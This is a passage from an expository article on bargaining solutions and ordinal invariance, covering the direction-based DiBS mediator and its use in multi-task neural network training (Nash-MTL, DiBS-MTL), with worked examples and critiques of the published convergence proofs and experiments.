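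A mediator could also measure gains from a different point. *Individual rationality and bargaining* (Diskin and Felsenthal, 2007) argues that no rational party should accept less than the worst it could get from any Pareto optimal agreement, or less than it could get by acting alone, and proposes a new reference point based on these minimums. If the firms can only divide the $100,000 between them, the worst efficient division gives a firm nothing, so the reference point is 0 for both, whatever agent 1 threatens. Symmetry then again gives an equal split. Agent 1 would still prefer $50,000 to carrying out the threat and losing $20,000, so the equal split is individually rational even if the threat is real. Whether the split holds depends on whether agent 1 can reject the mediator's proposal and demand another.

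## What can a mediator do who knows only which way each agent wants to move?

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules require the mediator to know each agent's utility, apart from its zero and unit. If the mediator has the wrong utilities, it may propose the wrong agreement. On the line, where agent 1's cost is x² and agent 2's is (x−1)², both rules choose x = 0.5. Suppose the mediator has a different formula for agent 1's cost that ranks all the agreements in the same order and still puts the cost of failure at 1.

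| Agent 1's cost, according to the mediator | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x⁴ | 0.596 | 0.618 |
| x | 0.423 | 0.382 |

If the mediator assumes agent 1's cost is x⁴, agent 1 seems to mind a small move to the right very little, so both rules move the agreement right. If the mediator assumes the cost is x, agent 1 seems to mind more, and both rules move the agreement left. If the true cost is x², the first error raises agent 1's cost from 0.25 to 0.355 under the Nash rule, and the second lowers it to 0.179.

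Agent 1 therefore has a reason to cause the second error deliberately, just as a cautious agent has a reason to hide its caution. Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed in 1979 that under the Nash rule, each agent does best to report the least concave version of its preferences, whatever the other does. When two agents divide a single good and both report this way, they split it equally. The same happens on the line, where reports of x and 1−x bring the Nash solution back to 0.5. So the two distortions can cancel out, but an honest agent will lose to a strategic one.

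### Shapley's impossibility result

A mediator could avoid these problems with an *ordinally invariant* rule, which chooses the same agreement when an agent's utility function is replaced by another that ranks the agreements the same way. But Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that, for two agents, no ordinally invariant rule based on utilities alone always makes both better off. According to Kıbrıs, the only ordinally invariant rules for two agents are those that give one agent everything and the rule that always chooses disagreement.

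We can see why on the line by replacing agent 1's cost x² with x⁴, and agent 2's cost (1−x)² with (1−x²)². Both agents rank the agreements as before, and failure still costs each of them 1. The new costs at any x are the old costs at x², so the set of available cost pairs hasn't changed. A rule that uses only the utilities therefore has the same inputs as before and must select the same pair of costs.

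Suppose the rule originally selected (0.25, 0.25), the costs at x = 0.5. After the change, those costs occur at x = 0.707, so the agreement moves there. Ordinal invariance requires it to stay at 0.5, so the rule fails. In general, the agreement moves from x to √x. Only x = 0 and x = 1 stay where they are, and at each of them one agent gains nothing.

The argument depends on a continuous range of agreements and only two agents. If two agents rank three contracts in opposite orders, no relabelling that preserves both rankings can move the middle contract, so a rule can select it consistently. Kıbrıs notes that many ordinally invariant rules exist when there are finitely many alternatives.

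Shapley found an ordinally invariant rule for three agents that works even for a continuous range. The first step starts from the disagreement point and finds a utility level for each agent such that any two agents can just reach their levels if the third stays at its disagreement utility. The step is then repeated from the new levels. If three agents are dividing a dollar and value money in proportion to the amount, the levels are 1/2, 1/4, 3/8, 5/16 and so on, which approach 1/3. Each step depends only on whether a combination of levels is just feasible, and order-preserving changes to the utilities don't affect that. With two agents, the same procedure alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Zvi Safra and Dov Samet extended the three-agent rule to larger groups in 2004.

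### Looking beyond the utilities

Zhang and Zhang (2014) complain in *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* that none of the ordinal rules for larger groups has strong intuitive support. For two agents, they propose keeping track of what the agents are negotiating over, which Nash's model discards.

In one example, a couple are planning next year's budget. The husband wants a new car and, less urgently, a domestic holiday. The wife wants, in order, an overseas holiday, a new kitchen and no borrowing. They can't take two holidays, and paying for both the car and the overseas holiday would require a loan. If we grant their wishes in order of priority, skipping any that conflict with those already granted, they get the car, the overseas holiday and the kitchen, and they take out the loan. This procedure uses no utility numbers. If the wife had ranked avoiding debt first,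 it would have given them the car and the domestic holiday.

This works because the priorities and the logical links between the wishes provide information that a set of utility pairs leaves out. But it treats the husband's first wish as comparable to the wife's first wish. Zhang and Zhang intend their model mainly for discrete choices like these. For continuous choices, a mediator can instead use the distance between two agreements in the decision space.

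### Directions from yes-or-no questions

The mediator in Gupta and colleagues' paper has a *direction oracle* for each agent, which gives only the direction in which the agent would most like the current proposal to move. This direction is the vector −∇ℓ(x)/‖∇ℓ(x)‖, where ℓ is the agent's cost, x is the current proposal and ‖ ‖ means length. The vector always has length 1, so it doesn't show how much the agent wants to move. Applying an order-preserving function with positive slope to the cost doesn't change the vector.

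People can't usually state a gradient, but they can often say which of two proposals they prefer. Gupta and colleagues therefore build the direction oracle from a *comparison oracle*, in which the mediator asks whether an agent prefers another agreement to the current one and the agent answers "yes", "no" or "indifferent". On the line, one question about a small step to the right is enough. With many variables, the mediator can ask about small steps in random directions, reverse the steps the agent dislikes, and average the results. The average points roughly in the preferred direction, and more questions make it more accurate.

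The mediator can use the same answers to search for an agent's *ideal point*, the agreement the agent would choose if it alone decided. This is harder when the agent's cost function isn't convex. *Finding Stationary Points by Comparisons* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for finding a point where the function is nearly flat. It uses on the order of n²/ε^1.5 comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of variables and ε is the remaining slope. Reducing ε a hundredfold therefore takes about a thousand times as many comparisons. The point it finds may still not be the agent's ideal.

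Gupta and colleagues proved that no deterministic algorithm that learns only which direction each agent wants to move can find the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in every problem. For example, the costs x² and x⁴ produce the same directions everywhere on the line, so the algorithm must return the same agreement for both, but the Nash solution is 0.5 for x² and 0.596 for x⁴. Randomising wouldn't help, because the algorithm's answers would have the same distribution in both cases.

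The simplest alternative is to add the agents' unit directions and take a small step that way. On the line, agent 1's direction is −1 and agent 2's is +1 at every x between 0 and 1. The sum is zero, so the mediator stops wherever it starts. With two agents, the directions also cancel at any stationary agreement where neither gradient is zero, because the gradients must point in opposite directions. The method can find an efficient agreement, but its starting point determines which one.

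### Weighting each agent by distance

Gupta and colleagues solve this by giving more weight to agents that are farther from their ideal points. Their method, the Direction-based Bargaining Solution (DiBS), repeats the update

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − αₖ Σᵢ ‖xₖ − x*ᵢ‖ · ∇ℓᵢ(xₖ)/‖∇ℓᵢ(xₖ)‖,

where x*ᵢ is agent i's ideal point and αₖ is a step size. An agent at its ideal point has a distance of zero and so doesn't affect the update.

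Suppose the proposal is x = 0.9, with agent 1's ideal point 0.9 to the left and agent 2's 0.1 to the right. With a step size of 0.1, the proposal moves left by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.08, to 0.82. It keeps moving left until the two distances are equal, at 0.5. Changing agent 1's cost function to x⁴ or x does not change these moves, because the directions and ideal points stay the same.

On a line where each agent's cost keeps rising as x moves away from its ideal in either direction, each agent contributes x − x*ᵢ to the sum. The sum is zero at the average of the ideal points, so DiBS picks that average whatever the costs are otherwise. The same holds in more dimensions if each agent cares only about distance from its ideal. For the three delivery companies with premises at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), DiBS puts the depot at about (1.33, 1.33), whereas setting the sum of unit directions to zero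 puts it at about (0.85, 0.85).

When two agents' costs have more complicated shapes, DiBS stops at a Pareto stationary agreement that is equally far from both ideal points, because the agents' directions cancel only if they are opposite and have equal weights. If there are several such agreements, the result may depend on where the mediator starts.

An agent can still manipulate the outcome by misreporting its ideal point. If agent 1's ideal is 0.4 and agent 2's is 1, DiBS chooses 0.7. By answering every question as if its ideal were 0, agent 1 can move the agreement to 0.5, much closer to what it wants. Gupta and colleagues describe the method as robust to exaggeration, but that applies only to exaggerating the strength of a preference. An agent that values its privacy may also object that the mediator needs to know its ideal point.

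### What the theorems establish

The paper proves that any agreement where the update stops is Pareto stationary. At such a point, weighting each agent i's gradient in proportion to ‖x − x*ᵢ‖/‖∇ℓᵢ(x)‖ makes the weighted gradients sum to zero. If the costs are also strictly convex, the agreement is strongly Pareto optimal.

The method is ordinally invariant, and it treats the agents symmetrically because swapping their labels doesn't change the sum. Gupta and colleagues also claim that it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives if there is only one stopping point.

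Their main theorem is that DiBS converges to its set of stopping points from any starting point. They assume that the costs are smooth and *strongly convex*, meaning that the costs curve upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. The step sizes must shrink fast enough that their squares have a finite sum, but slowly enough that the step sizes themselves have an infinite sum. A step size of 1/k at iteration k satisfies both conditions.

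The published proof of convergence has a gap. It covers a continuous version of the method, in which the proposal x moves with velocity −h(x), where h(x) is the sum in the update. The proof is meant to show that the length of h(x) decreases until the proposal stops, and for this it needs v · ∇h(x)v to be positive for every direction v, where ∇h is the matrix of h's derivatives. It shows this for directions parallel to an agent's gradient and for those perpendicular to it, and concludes that it holds for all directions. But a general direction combines the two, which adds cross terms that the proof leaves out.

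The cross terms can be large. Take an agent with cost ½(x₁² + 100x₂²), which is smooth and strongly convex. At the point (1, 0.01), the symmetric part of its contribution to ∇h is approximately

[[1.06, −17.5], [−17.5, 35.4]].

For v = (2, 1), the quantity that should be positive is about −30. With a second agent whose cost is half the squared distance from (−8, −4), the length of h(x) is increasing at the same point, although according to the proof it must fall.

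The gap doesn't refute the theorem, and with two variables, at least, a different argument repairs the continuous version. Each agent's contribution makes the movement shrink small areas, so a proposal can't circle a closed loop forever, because the movement would have to preserve the area inside the loop. By the Poincaré-Bendixson theorem, a bounded path in the plane that doesn't approach such a loop must approach stopping points. This argument fails with three or more variables, because shrinking volumes don't rule out endless cycling there.

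Murthy and colleagues later gave a proof for non-convex costs. They conclude that if the proposals stay within a bounded region, some subsequence of them converges to a Pareto stationary agreement. This proof also has a gap, because it assumes a fixed limit on how many steps the proposals take each time they leave the neighbourhood of a point and return, which they do repeatedly. The steps shrink towards zero, so covering the same distance takes more and more of them, and no such limit exists. The argument therefore doesn't prove convergence without convexity, even if the method converges in practice.

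### Ten agents in formation

The first of Gupta and colleagues' two experiments used non-convex costs. Ten agents on a square of side 10 had to agree on where each would stand, so an agreement consisted of 20 coordinates. The agents were divided into odd-numbered and even-numbered groups. Each agent wanted to be near the centre, about 0.55 from the others in its group and about 2.75 from agents in the other group. They started on a circle of radius 3.

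The researchers ran DiBS and a Nash solver for 5,000 steps each, and computed a Kalai-Smorodinsky solution directly. DiBS used only directions, while the other two methods used the full costs. All three produced sensible formations. DiBS kept agents slightly closer to the centre, and the other two kept similar agents slightly closer together.

They then squared the odd-numbered agents' costs, keeping the signs. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky formations changed completely and favoured the odd agents, while the DiBS formation stayed the same.

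This result illustrates the invariance theorem but adds little evidence for it, because DiBS received the same information in both runs. The Nash solution changed because the distortion squared the odd agents' gains, since the disagreement cost was 0 and all the costs were negative. Maximising the product of the gains then gives a weighted Nash solution in which each odd agent has twice the exponent of an even one.

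The comparison with Kalai-Smorodinsky is less clear. Gupta and colleagues write that they required equal improvements for all agents, which is the egalitarian criterion unless they measured each improvement as a fraction of the agent's maximum. They also judged the formations by eye, without a numerical measure of fairness.

DiBS is also difficult to apply here because each agent has many ideal points. An agent's ideal formation has it at the centre with the others around it, and rotating the others doesn't change its cost. The agent's distance from the current proposal therefore depends on which ideal point the mediator uses.

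### Investing through comparisons

The second experiment tested whether yes-or-no answers could replace exact directions. Its mediator invested a shared fund for ten investors, and the decision was what fraction of the fund to put in each stock. Investor i's cost was

x · Σᵢx − λᵢμᵢ · x,

where μᵢ is the list of expected returns, Σᵢ is the matrix that measures how the returns vary together, and λᵢ says how much the investor values return relative to risk. The researchers drew λᵢ at random between 0 and 0.1, and estimated the returns and risks from whatever period of price history the investor used. All periods ended on December 31, 2023.

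The researchers generated 100 scenarios each for 5, 10, 20 and 50 stocks. At every step, the mediator asked each investor 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 questions. They scored the resulting portfolio by its distance from the one that DiBS reached with exact directions, divided by the starting portfolio's distance from that same portfolio. A score of 0 means the two methods reached the same portfolio, and 1 means the comparison method ended as far from the exact-direction portfolio as it started.

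Accuracy improved with more questions and declined with more stocks. The median score was below 1 even with far fewer questions per step than stocks. The trends were similar with two, three and five investors.

A score below 1 is a modest standard, since it only requires the mediator to end up closer to the target than it began. The method also ran for up to 1,000 steps, so each investor could face 10 million questions at 10,000 per step, or 1,000 at one per step. A program acting for an investor could answer 1,000 questions, but few people would.

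The experiment also went beyond the theorem's assumptions. A risk matrix estimated from five days of returns on ten or more stocks can't have positive curvature in every direction, so an investor who used only the last five days did not have a strongly convex cost function. The mediator also couldn't hold a negative amount of any stock. If a step would have made a holding negative, the program cut the step size by a factor of ten, and it stopped when the step size fell below 10⁻¹². It could therefore stop because one stock had reached zero, even if all the investors would still have gained from moving money between the others.

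### An agent that would rather walk away

DiBS doesn't use the disagreement point. Suppose that agent 1 loses only 0.1 if bargaining fails, while agent 2 still loses the full 1. The directions and ideal points are unchanged, so DiBS still gives 0.5. Agent 1's loss there is 0.25, so it would prefer no agreement. The Nash rule does use the disagreement point and gives about 0.176, where agent 1 loses only 0.031.

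A mediator can fix this without asking for utilities, by asking each agent whether it prefers a proposal to no deal and ruling out the proposals that anyone rejects. On the line, this leaves the agreements from 0 to about 0.316. Agent 2 likes 0.316 best among these, and if the mediator uses that as agent 2's ideal point, DiBS chooses 0.158. The result is individually rational and doesn't change if anyone re-expresses the costs. But agent 2's new ideal is on the edge of the decision space, where its cost is still falling, so the paper's theorems no longer apply directly.

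If no one can leave, as when a designer is balancing the tasks of a single neural network, the missing disagreement point matters less.

### The choice of units

A more basic difficulty is that distances depend on how the mediator describes the agreements. Suppose it records each agreement on the line as z = x². The agents' ideal points are then z = 0 and z = 1, and DiBS chooses z = 0.5, which is x = 0.707, even though the agents' preferences and the available agreements are the same as before.

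Shapley's argument shows that this is unavoidable on the line. Moving every agreement from x to x² preserves both agents' rankings, so a rule that uses only those rankings cannot single out an agreement between the two ends. DiBS can choose 0.5 only because someone has set a measure of distance that puts it halfway.

The distance has a natural meaning when the agents are placing a depot on a map, but it is harder to justify when an agreement combines different kinds of quantities. Suppose two firms are choosing a budget of x million dollars and a launch date y years from now. Firm 1 wants to spend nothing and launch at once, and it tries to minimize x² + 4y². Firm 2 wants to spend $1 million and wait a year, and it tries to minimize 4(x−1)² + (y−1)².

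With these units, DiBS selects a budget of $800,000 and a delay of 0.2 years. Each firm gets most of what it wants on the issue it cares about more, and each has a cost of 0.8. If the mediator measures the delay in months instead, the delay counts for much more in the distances, and DiBS selects a budget of about $940,000 and a delay of about six months. Firm 1's cost rises to 1.87 and firm 2's falls to 0.27.

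The mediator can therefore favour one side by choosing the units, perhaps without realising it. The firms could agree on the units first, but then they would have to bargain over them. Even with portfolios, where every variable is a fraction of the same fund, the usual distance is questionable because it treats moving 10 percent of the fund between two nearly identical oil companies the same as moving 10 percent from an oil company to a hospital chain.

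### Options that disappear

Suppose a new rule limits agreements on the line to the range between 0 and 0.6. The midpoint of the original line, 0.5, is still available, but agent 2's favourite available agreement is now 0.6. If the mediator treats 0.6 as agent 2's ideal point, DiBS moves from 0.5 to 0.3. The Nash solution stays at 0.5, as independence of irrelevant alternatives requires, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves only to about 0.435.

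This doesn't contradict Gupta and colleagues' theorem, because they assume that every agent's ideal point stays in the decision space. But that assumption means the theorem covers only the removal of options that no agent likes best.

The move to 0.3 may not be a fault. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) argue that the available options can affect what is fair, and borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Someone may decline the last apple in a basket but take one when there are two, because taking the last one leaves none for others. On this view, agent 2's claim could reasonably weaken when its best option disappears.

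Peitler and Schlag also consider judging the available options against everything that could have been available. A mediator could similarly keep measuring agent 2's distance from x = 1, even though it can no longer choose x = 1. DiBS would then stay at 0.5. But the mediator would have to justify using the larger set. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who can freely choose the reference set can justify almost any decision.

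### How much does each agent care?

Ordinal invariance also has a drawback when the utility numbers are right. Suppose agent 1's cost really is x²⁰, so it hardly minds anything except agreements close to 1. DiBS still returns 0.5, where agent 1's cost is practically zero and agent 2's is 0.25. At x = 0.8, agent 1's cost would be only 0.012, and agent 2's would fall to 0.04. The mediator can't take advantage of this because it can't distinguish an agent that barely cares from one that cares a great deal but wants to move the same way.

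Peitler and Schlag illustrate the problem with an example from the economist David Pearce. Five children face two options. Under the first, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the mediator knows only which option each child prefers, it has four votes for the first and one for the second.

DiBS gives more weight to agents that are far from their ideal points, but distance is an unreliable measure of how much the outcome matters to an agent. An agent may hardly care that it is far from its ideal point, or it may find even a small change disastrous.

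Zhang and Zhang argue that a bargaining model needs more information than the order of preferences, such as the agents' attitudes to risk. A mediator can learn about these through yes-or-no questions too, if it can ask about gambles. For example, it could ask agent 1 whether it prefers x = 0.5 for certain to a gamble with a 3/4 chance of x = 0 and a 1/4 chance of no deal, where no deal has a cost of 1. If agent 1's cost is x², it is indifferent, since both options have an expected cost of 0.25. If its cost is x⁴, it prefers x = 0.5, which has a cost of only 0.0625. The proof that a mediator can't recover the Nash solution from directions alone doesn't apply when the mediator can ask such questions, because the answers distinguish between cost functions that produce the same directions.

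## How does bargaining among objectives train one model for many tasks?

When engineers train one neural network to do several tasks, each task's error, or *loss*, is what one agent tries to minimize. They usually aim for Pareto stationarity because the losses aren't convex, and without convexity, gradient methods can generally guarantee only a stationary point, even for a single task. Each training step also uses only the gradients at the current parameters, so it can't compare those parameters with distant alternatives.

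The simplest method adds up the tasks' gradients and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. If one task's gradient is much longer than the others, it almost entirely determines the direction.

### A bargain over every update

*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) treats each update as a bargaining problem among the tasks. Its method, Nash-MTL, subtracts a vector Δθ from the parameters θ. The available agreements are all vectors no longer than some small ε, and the disagreement point is no update. Task i's utility is gᵢ · Δθ, where gᵢ is the gradient of its loss, so the utility is, to first order, the amount by which the update reduces that loss.

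The Nash solution maximises the product of these gains or, equivalently, the sum of their logarithms,

log(g₁ · Δθ) + … + log(g_K · Δθ), for K tasks.

If an update helps every task, a longer update in the same direction helps more, so the best one has length ε. The gradient of the sum there must point the same way as Δθ, because otherwise turning Δθ slightly would increase the sum. That gradient is

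g₁/(g₁ · Δθ) + … + g_K/(g_K · Δθ).

So, apart from its length, Δθ is a weighted sum of the tasks' gradients in which each weight αᵢ equals 1/(gᵢ · Δθ). If G is the matrix whose columns are the gradients, then Δθ = Gα, and the condition on the weights becomes

GᵀGα = 1/α,

where 1/α is the list of reciprocals 1/αᵢ.

Suppose g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (0, 10). The condition gives α₁ = 1/α₁ and 100α₂ = 1/α₂, so α = (1, 0.1) and the update is (1, 1). The table compares this update with those from two other rules, each scaled to the same length.

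| Rule for the update | Update | Gain to task 1 | Gain to task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the sum of the gains | (0.14, 1.41) | 0.14 | 14.07 |
| Maximise the product (Nash-MTL) | (1, 1) | 1 | 10 |
| Maximise the smallest gain | (1.41, 0.14) | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The first rule is utilitarian and amounts to adding the gradients. The last is egalitarian, and Hu and colleagues show that it is the same as Désidéri's algorithm, which steps against the shortest weighted average of the gradients and favours the task with the smallest gradient. When Navon and colleagues trained a network to label objects, judge depth and estimate the angles of surfaces in indoor scenes, Désidéri's algorithm favoured angle estimation and did poorly on the other two tasks.

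### When one task matters more

Engineers sometimes add tasks only because they help with a main one. For example, learning to judge depth can help a network label objects. These extra tasks need not count as much as the main one, so *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (Shamsian, Navon and colleagues, 2023) drops the symmetry axiom. Its method, AuxiNash, gives task i a bargaining weight pᵢ and maximises the sum of pᵢ log(gᵢ · Δθ), which changes the condition to GᵀGα = p/α. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in the example above, the update becomes (0.89, 0.45), so the parameters move twice as far in task 1's direction as in task 2's when task 1 has four times the weight.

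The program learns the weights during training by estimating how changing each one would affect the main task's loss on data held back from training. In a small test with one helpful and one harmful extra task, it learned to ignore the harmful one.

### Convergence

Navon and colleagues proved that with suitable step sizes, Nash-MTL lowers every loss at every step, and that a subsequence of the parameter settings converges to a Pareto stationary point. They assume that the losses are smooth and bounded below, and that the parameters can't grow without bound while the losses stay low. If the losses are also convex, the whole sequence converges to a point they call Pareto optimal, though their proof shows only weak Pareto optimality.

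The proof also assumes that the gradients are *linearly independent* except at stationary points, meaning that no gradient is a weighted sum of the others. It shows that the gradients become dependent in the limit, so by this assumption the limit is stationary. Dependence alone wouldn't be enough, because two tasks with the same nonzero gradient have dependent gradients, but a step against that gradient would help both.

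Navon and colleagues checked this by tracking the smallest singular value of GᵀG, which is zero when the gradients are dependent. It stayed fairly large in the indoor-scene experiment but fell to about 10⁻⁸ in an experiment where a network predicted 11 properties of molecules, so the gradients there were close to dependent.

The update itself doesn't require independence. The condition GᵀGα = 1/α says that the function

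½‖Gα‖² − (log α₁ + … + log α_K)

has zero slope. This function is strictly convex, and it has exactly one minimum whenever the current parameters are not Pareto stationary. The weights are therefore unique even if two tasks are identical.

Hu and colleagues also removed the independence assumption from the convergence result, and worked out how fast training approaches stationarity. They rescaled the weights to add up to 1, which makes the update d a weighted average of the gradients. So d is at least as long as the shortest such average, whose length γ is zero exactly when the parameters are Pareto stationary.

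Since d harms no task, the sum of the tasks' gains is at least their weighted average, which is d · d = ‖d‖². A step of size 1/L therefore lowers the total loss by at least ‖d‖²/(2L), where L limits how quickly the gradient of the total can change. If the total starts at F₀ and can't fall below zero, then within T steps γ must at some point be no more than

√(2LF₀/T).

Guaranteeing a γ one-tenth as large takes 100 times as many steps. If the losses are convex and all of them fall at every step, a weighted average of them approaches its minimum faster, with an error proportional to 1/T. These rates hold for Nash-MTL and any other method, including Désidéri's, whose update is a weighted average of the gradients and doesn't increase any task's loss to first order.

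The analysis assumes exact gradients, but engineers usually estimate them from small batches of data. Hu and colleagues leave that case for future work. A tiny γ also doesn't always mean that a stationary point is near. For example, measuring one task's loss in units a million times larger makes its gradient a million times shorter, so γ is tiny even far from any stationary point.

### Adding unit gradients

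DiBS weights each agent's preferred direction by the distance to that agent's ideal point, so it requires the ideal points. In training, nobody knows which parameters would be ideal for each task. DiBS-MTL, the version Murthy and colleagues developed for neural networks, therefore uses substitutes. At each training step, it draws a ball of radius ε around the current parameters and treats the farthest point in each task's preferred direction as that task's ideal.

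The multi-step version makes several DiBS updates inside the ball, recomputing the distances each time but keeping the directions fixed, and then moves the parameters. The one-step version makes a single update from the centre. All the substitute ideals are ε away from the centre, so the distances no longer matter and the update is just the sum of the unit gradients,

g₁/‖g₁‖ + … + g_K/‖g_K‖.

This is faster than solving for Nash-MTL's weights. Training on the indoor scenes took 819 minutes, compared with 1,031 for Nash-MTL, though the times were almost equal on the molecules.

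Murthy and colleagues stated a convergence theorem for DiBS with non-convex losses that doesn't require independent gradients. But its proof has a gap, and the theorem wouldn't apply to DiBS-MTL anyway, because it assumes fixed ideal points and DiBS-MTL's ideal points move at every step.

The one-step rule is also the simple sum that the same researchers, Gupta and colleagues, had earlier rejected as potentially unfair. It leaves out the weighting by distance that they had meant to fix this.

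The multi-step version doesn't fully restore it. In an appendix, Murthy and colleagues consider two tasks with losses x² + (y−1)² and x² + (y+1)². They criticise a rival method because it can stop at (0, 0.9), close to task 1's ideal, whereas DiBS would continue to (0, 0). But at (0, 0.9) the unit gradients cancel and the two substitute ideals are equally far away, so every version of DiBS-MTL stops there too, as does Nash-MTL.

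With two tasks, Nash-MTL and DiBS-MTL always update the model in the same direction. Rescaling both gradients to length 1 makes the tasks symmetric, so any efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant rule must choose the direction halfway between the two gradients.

With three or more tasks, Nash-MTL and the sum of unit gradients can give different updates. Suppose two tasks have the gradient (1, 0) and a third has (−0.87, 0.5), which points mostly the other way. For updates of length 1, the sum of unit gradients gives gains of about 0.91, 0.91 and −0.59, so the third task gets worse because the two similar tasks outweigh it. Nash-MTL gives gains of about 0.34, 0.34 and 0.18. It never chooses an update that harms a task at first order, because it maximizes the product of the gains.

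### Training a robot arm

Murthy and colleagues tested the one-step version on Meta-World MT10, a benchmark in which one network controls a simulated robot arm that must do ten tasks, such as opening a window or inserting a peg. The network learns from rewards and is scored by the fraction of tasks it completes. The researchers first used the standard rewards, then distorted the reward r for one task at a time, replacing it with r⁴ (keeping the sign of r) for reaching, eʳ for opening the window, and (5+r)⁴ for inserting the peg.

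| Method | Standard rewards | Reaching distorted | Window distorted | Peg distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step DiBS-MTL | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| FAMO | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Adding the losses | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.97 | diverged | diverged | diverged |

FAMO, which sets the tasks' weights from their losses, was the best competing method in all three distorted cases. Nash-MTL did best with the standard rewards, but each of the distortions made its training so unstable that repeated simulator errors left it without a score. Each score is the average, over ten runs, of the best result each run reached at any point in training.

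The differences are large and favour DiBS-MTL when nobody has put the rewards on sensible scales. But the researchers used only three distortions, which they chose arbitrarily, and applied each to a different task.

### Why did Nash-MTL fail?

Murthy and colleagues explain the results by saying that DiBS-MTL is unaffected by any order-preserving change to a loss, while the Nash solution is unaffected only by changes of zero and unit. That is true of a Nash bargain over the final losses. But Nash-MTL bargains over one update at a time, using only gradients. An order-preserving change to task i's loss multiplies its gradient by some positive number c, and

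log(c gᵢ · Δθ) = log c + log(gᵢ · Δθ).

The extra term log c is the same for every update, so the best update doesn't change. If g₂ in the first example grows from (0, 10) to (0, 1000), its weight falls from 0.1 to 0.001, and the update is still (1, 1). If the program solves the equation exactly, Nash-MTL has the same invariance as DiBS-MTL.

Its failures must therefore have another cause, possibly the solver, which only approximates the weights. In an appendix, Navon and colleagues report that a single round of their procedure solved the equation in 91.5 percent of training steps on the indoor scenes, and 20 rounds solved it in 93.5 percent. They used a single round for their own robot-arm experiments. The percentages come from losses of ordinary scale, and extreme scales could make the equation harder to solve.

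Murthy and colleagues also compared the methods on an artificial problem with two losses, raising one loss to the fourth power while keeping its sign. This multiplies that task's gradient by between about 0.26 and 32,000 along the Pareto frontier. Nash-MTL's results shifted in favour of the distorted task, but DiBS-MTL's did not. With two tasks, both methods give the same direction when computed exactly, so the bargaining rule can't have caused the shift.

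Their rerun of Nash-MTL on the molecules also suggests a problem with the implementation. Its errors averaged 165 percent above those of separately trained networks, whereas Navon and colleagues had reported 62 percent. Simply adding the losses gave 167 percent, and the two methods' errors were very close on every property, as one would expect if Nash-MTL's weights had stayed nearly equal.

Step length may matter too. The exact Nash-MTL update has length √K, because ‖Gα‖² = α · GᵀGα is a sum of K terms αᵢ × 1/αᵢ, so it doesn't shrink near a stationary point. When two gradients are 170 degrees apart, the sum of the unit gradients has length 0.17, but the Nash-MTL update still has length 1.41. The official program fixes the length at 1, and Hu and colleagues found that it overshot and became unstable when they trained a network to predict incomes accurately and fairly.

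Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 fixed this, but it makes the length of the step depend on the units. The rescaled update is (0.91, 0.91) with g₂ = (0, 10) and (0.5, 0.5) with g₂ = (0, 1).

Distorting a reward can also change the task. Suppose one way of moving the arm earns a reward of 2 on each of two steps, and another earns 3 and then 0. The first is better, with a total of 4 rather than 3. Raising each reward to the fourth power makes the second better, with a total of 81 rather than 32. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that their distortions may not preserve the order of the losses, in which case neither method's invariance applies. DiBS-MTL's drop from 0.89 to 0.70 when the peg task's reward is distorted is a sign of this.

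Overshooting can't be the whole explanation, since Nash-MTL also takes fixed-length steps with the standard rewards and does best there. The solver and the altered rewards are more likely causes. Repeating the experiment with an exact solver would help separate these two causes, and should be feasible because finding the weights is a convex problem with one unknown per task.

### Fair steps and fair results

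A Nash-MTL update is balanced in that, if it were replaced by any other update of the same length or shorter, the average percentage change in the tasks' gains would be zero or negative. This applies only to individual steps, so training can still end with some tasks doing much better than others.

Suppose training starts at x = 2 for the two agents on the line, whose costs are x² and (x−1)². Moving left lowers both costs, so every method here moves left. With small steps, they all stop at about x = 1, because going further would raise agent 2's cost. At x = 1, agent 2's cost is 0, while agent 1's is still 1. A single Nash bargain over the whole move, with x = 2 as the disagreement point, would have chosen x = 0.78 and cut agent 1's cost to 0.61.

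The stepwise method misses this agreement because it makes the current parameters the new disagreement point after every step. It therefore doesn't compensate agent 1 for earlier steps that helped agent 2 more, and once the parameters are stationary, no direction improves both agents' objectives to first order. Which stationary point the network reaches depends on its starting parameters and the path it took.

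In Navon and colleagues' molecule experiment, Nash-MTL had the best average of all the joint methods, but its results were uneven across properties. Compared with separately trained networks, its error was 19 percent higher on the zero-point vibrational energy and 382 percent higher on a measure of the molecule's spatial extent. The second property alone accounts for more than half of the average shortfall.

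The joint network had a higher error than the separate networks on all 11 tasks. If the tasks would be trained separately without an agreement, the joint network isn't individually rational for any of them. Nash-MTL can't detect this, because its disagreement point is leaving the parameters unchanged. An engineer might still prefer the joint network because one network is cheaper to run than 11, but no task's loss includes that saving.

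## How can one check that a proposed agreement meets these conditions?

The right test depends on what the checker knows. A mediator with a complete list of contracts and every agent's ranking of them can determine whether a proposal is Pareto optimal by comparing it with each alternative. A mediator that knows only the agents' gradients can test for Pareto stationarity but may be unable to determine whether the proposal is Pareto optimal. Some tests are conclusive only when a proposal passes, and others only when it fails.

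### When the contracts fit on a list

If the list of possible contracts is short, one can compare the proposal with every other contract on it. If another contract dominates the proposal, the proposal is not strongly Pareto optimal. Otherwise, it is strongly Pareto optimal among the listed contracts, but an unlisted contract or a coin toss between contracts could still dominate it.

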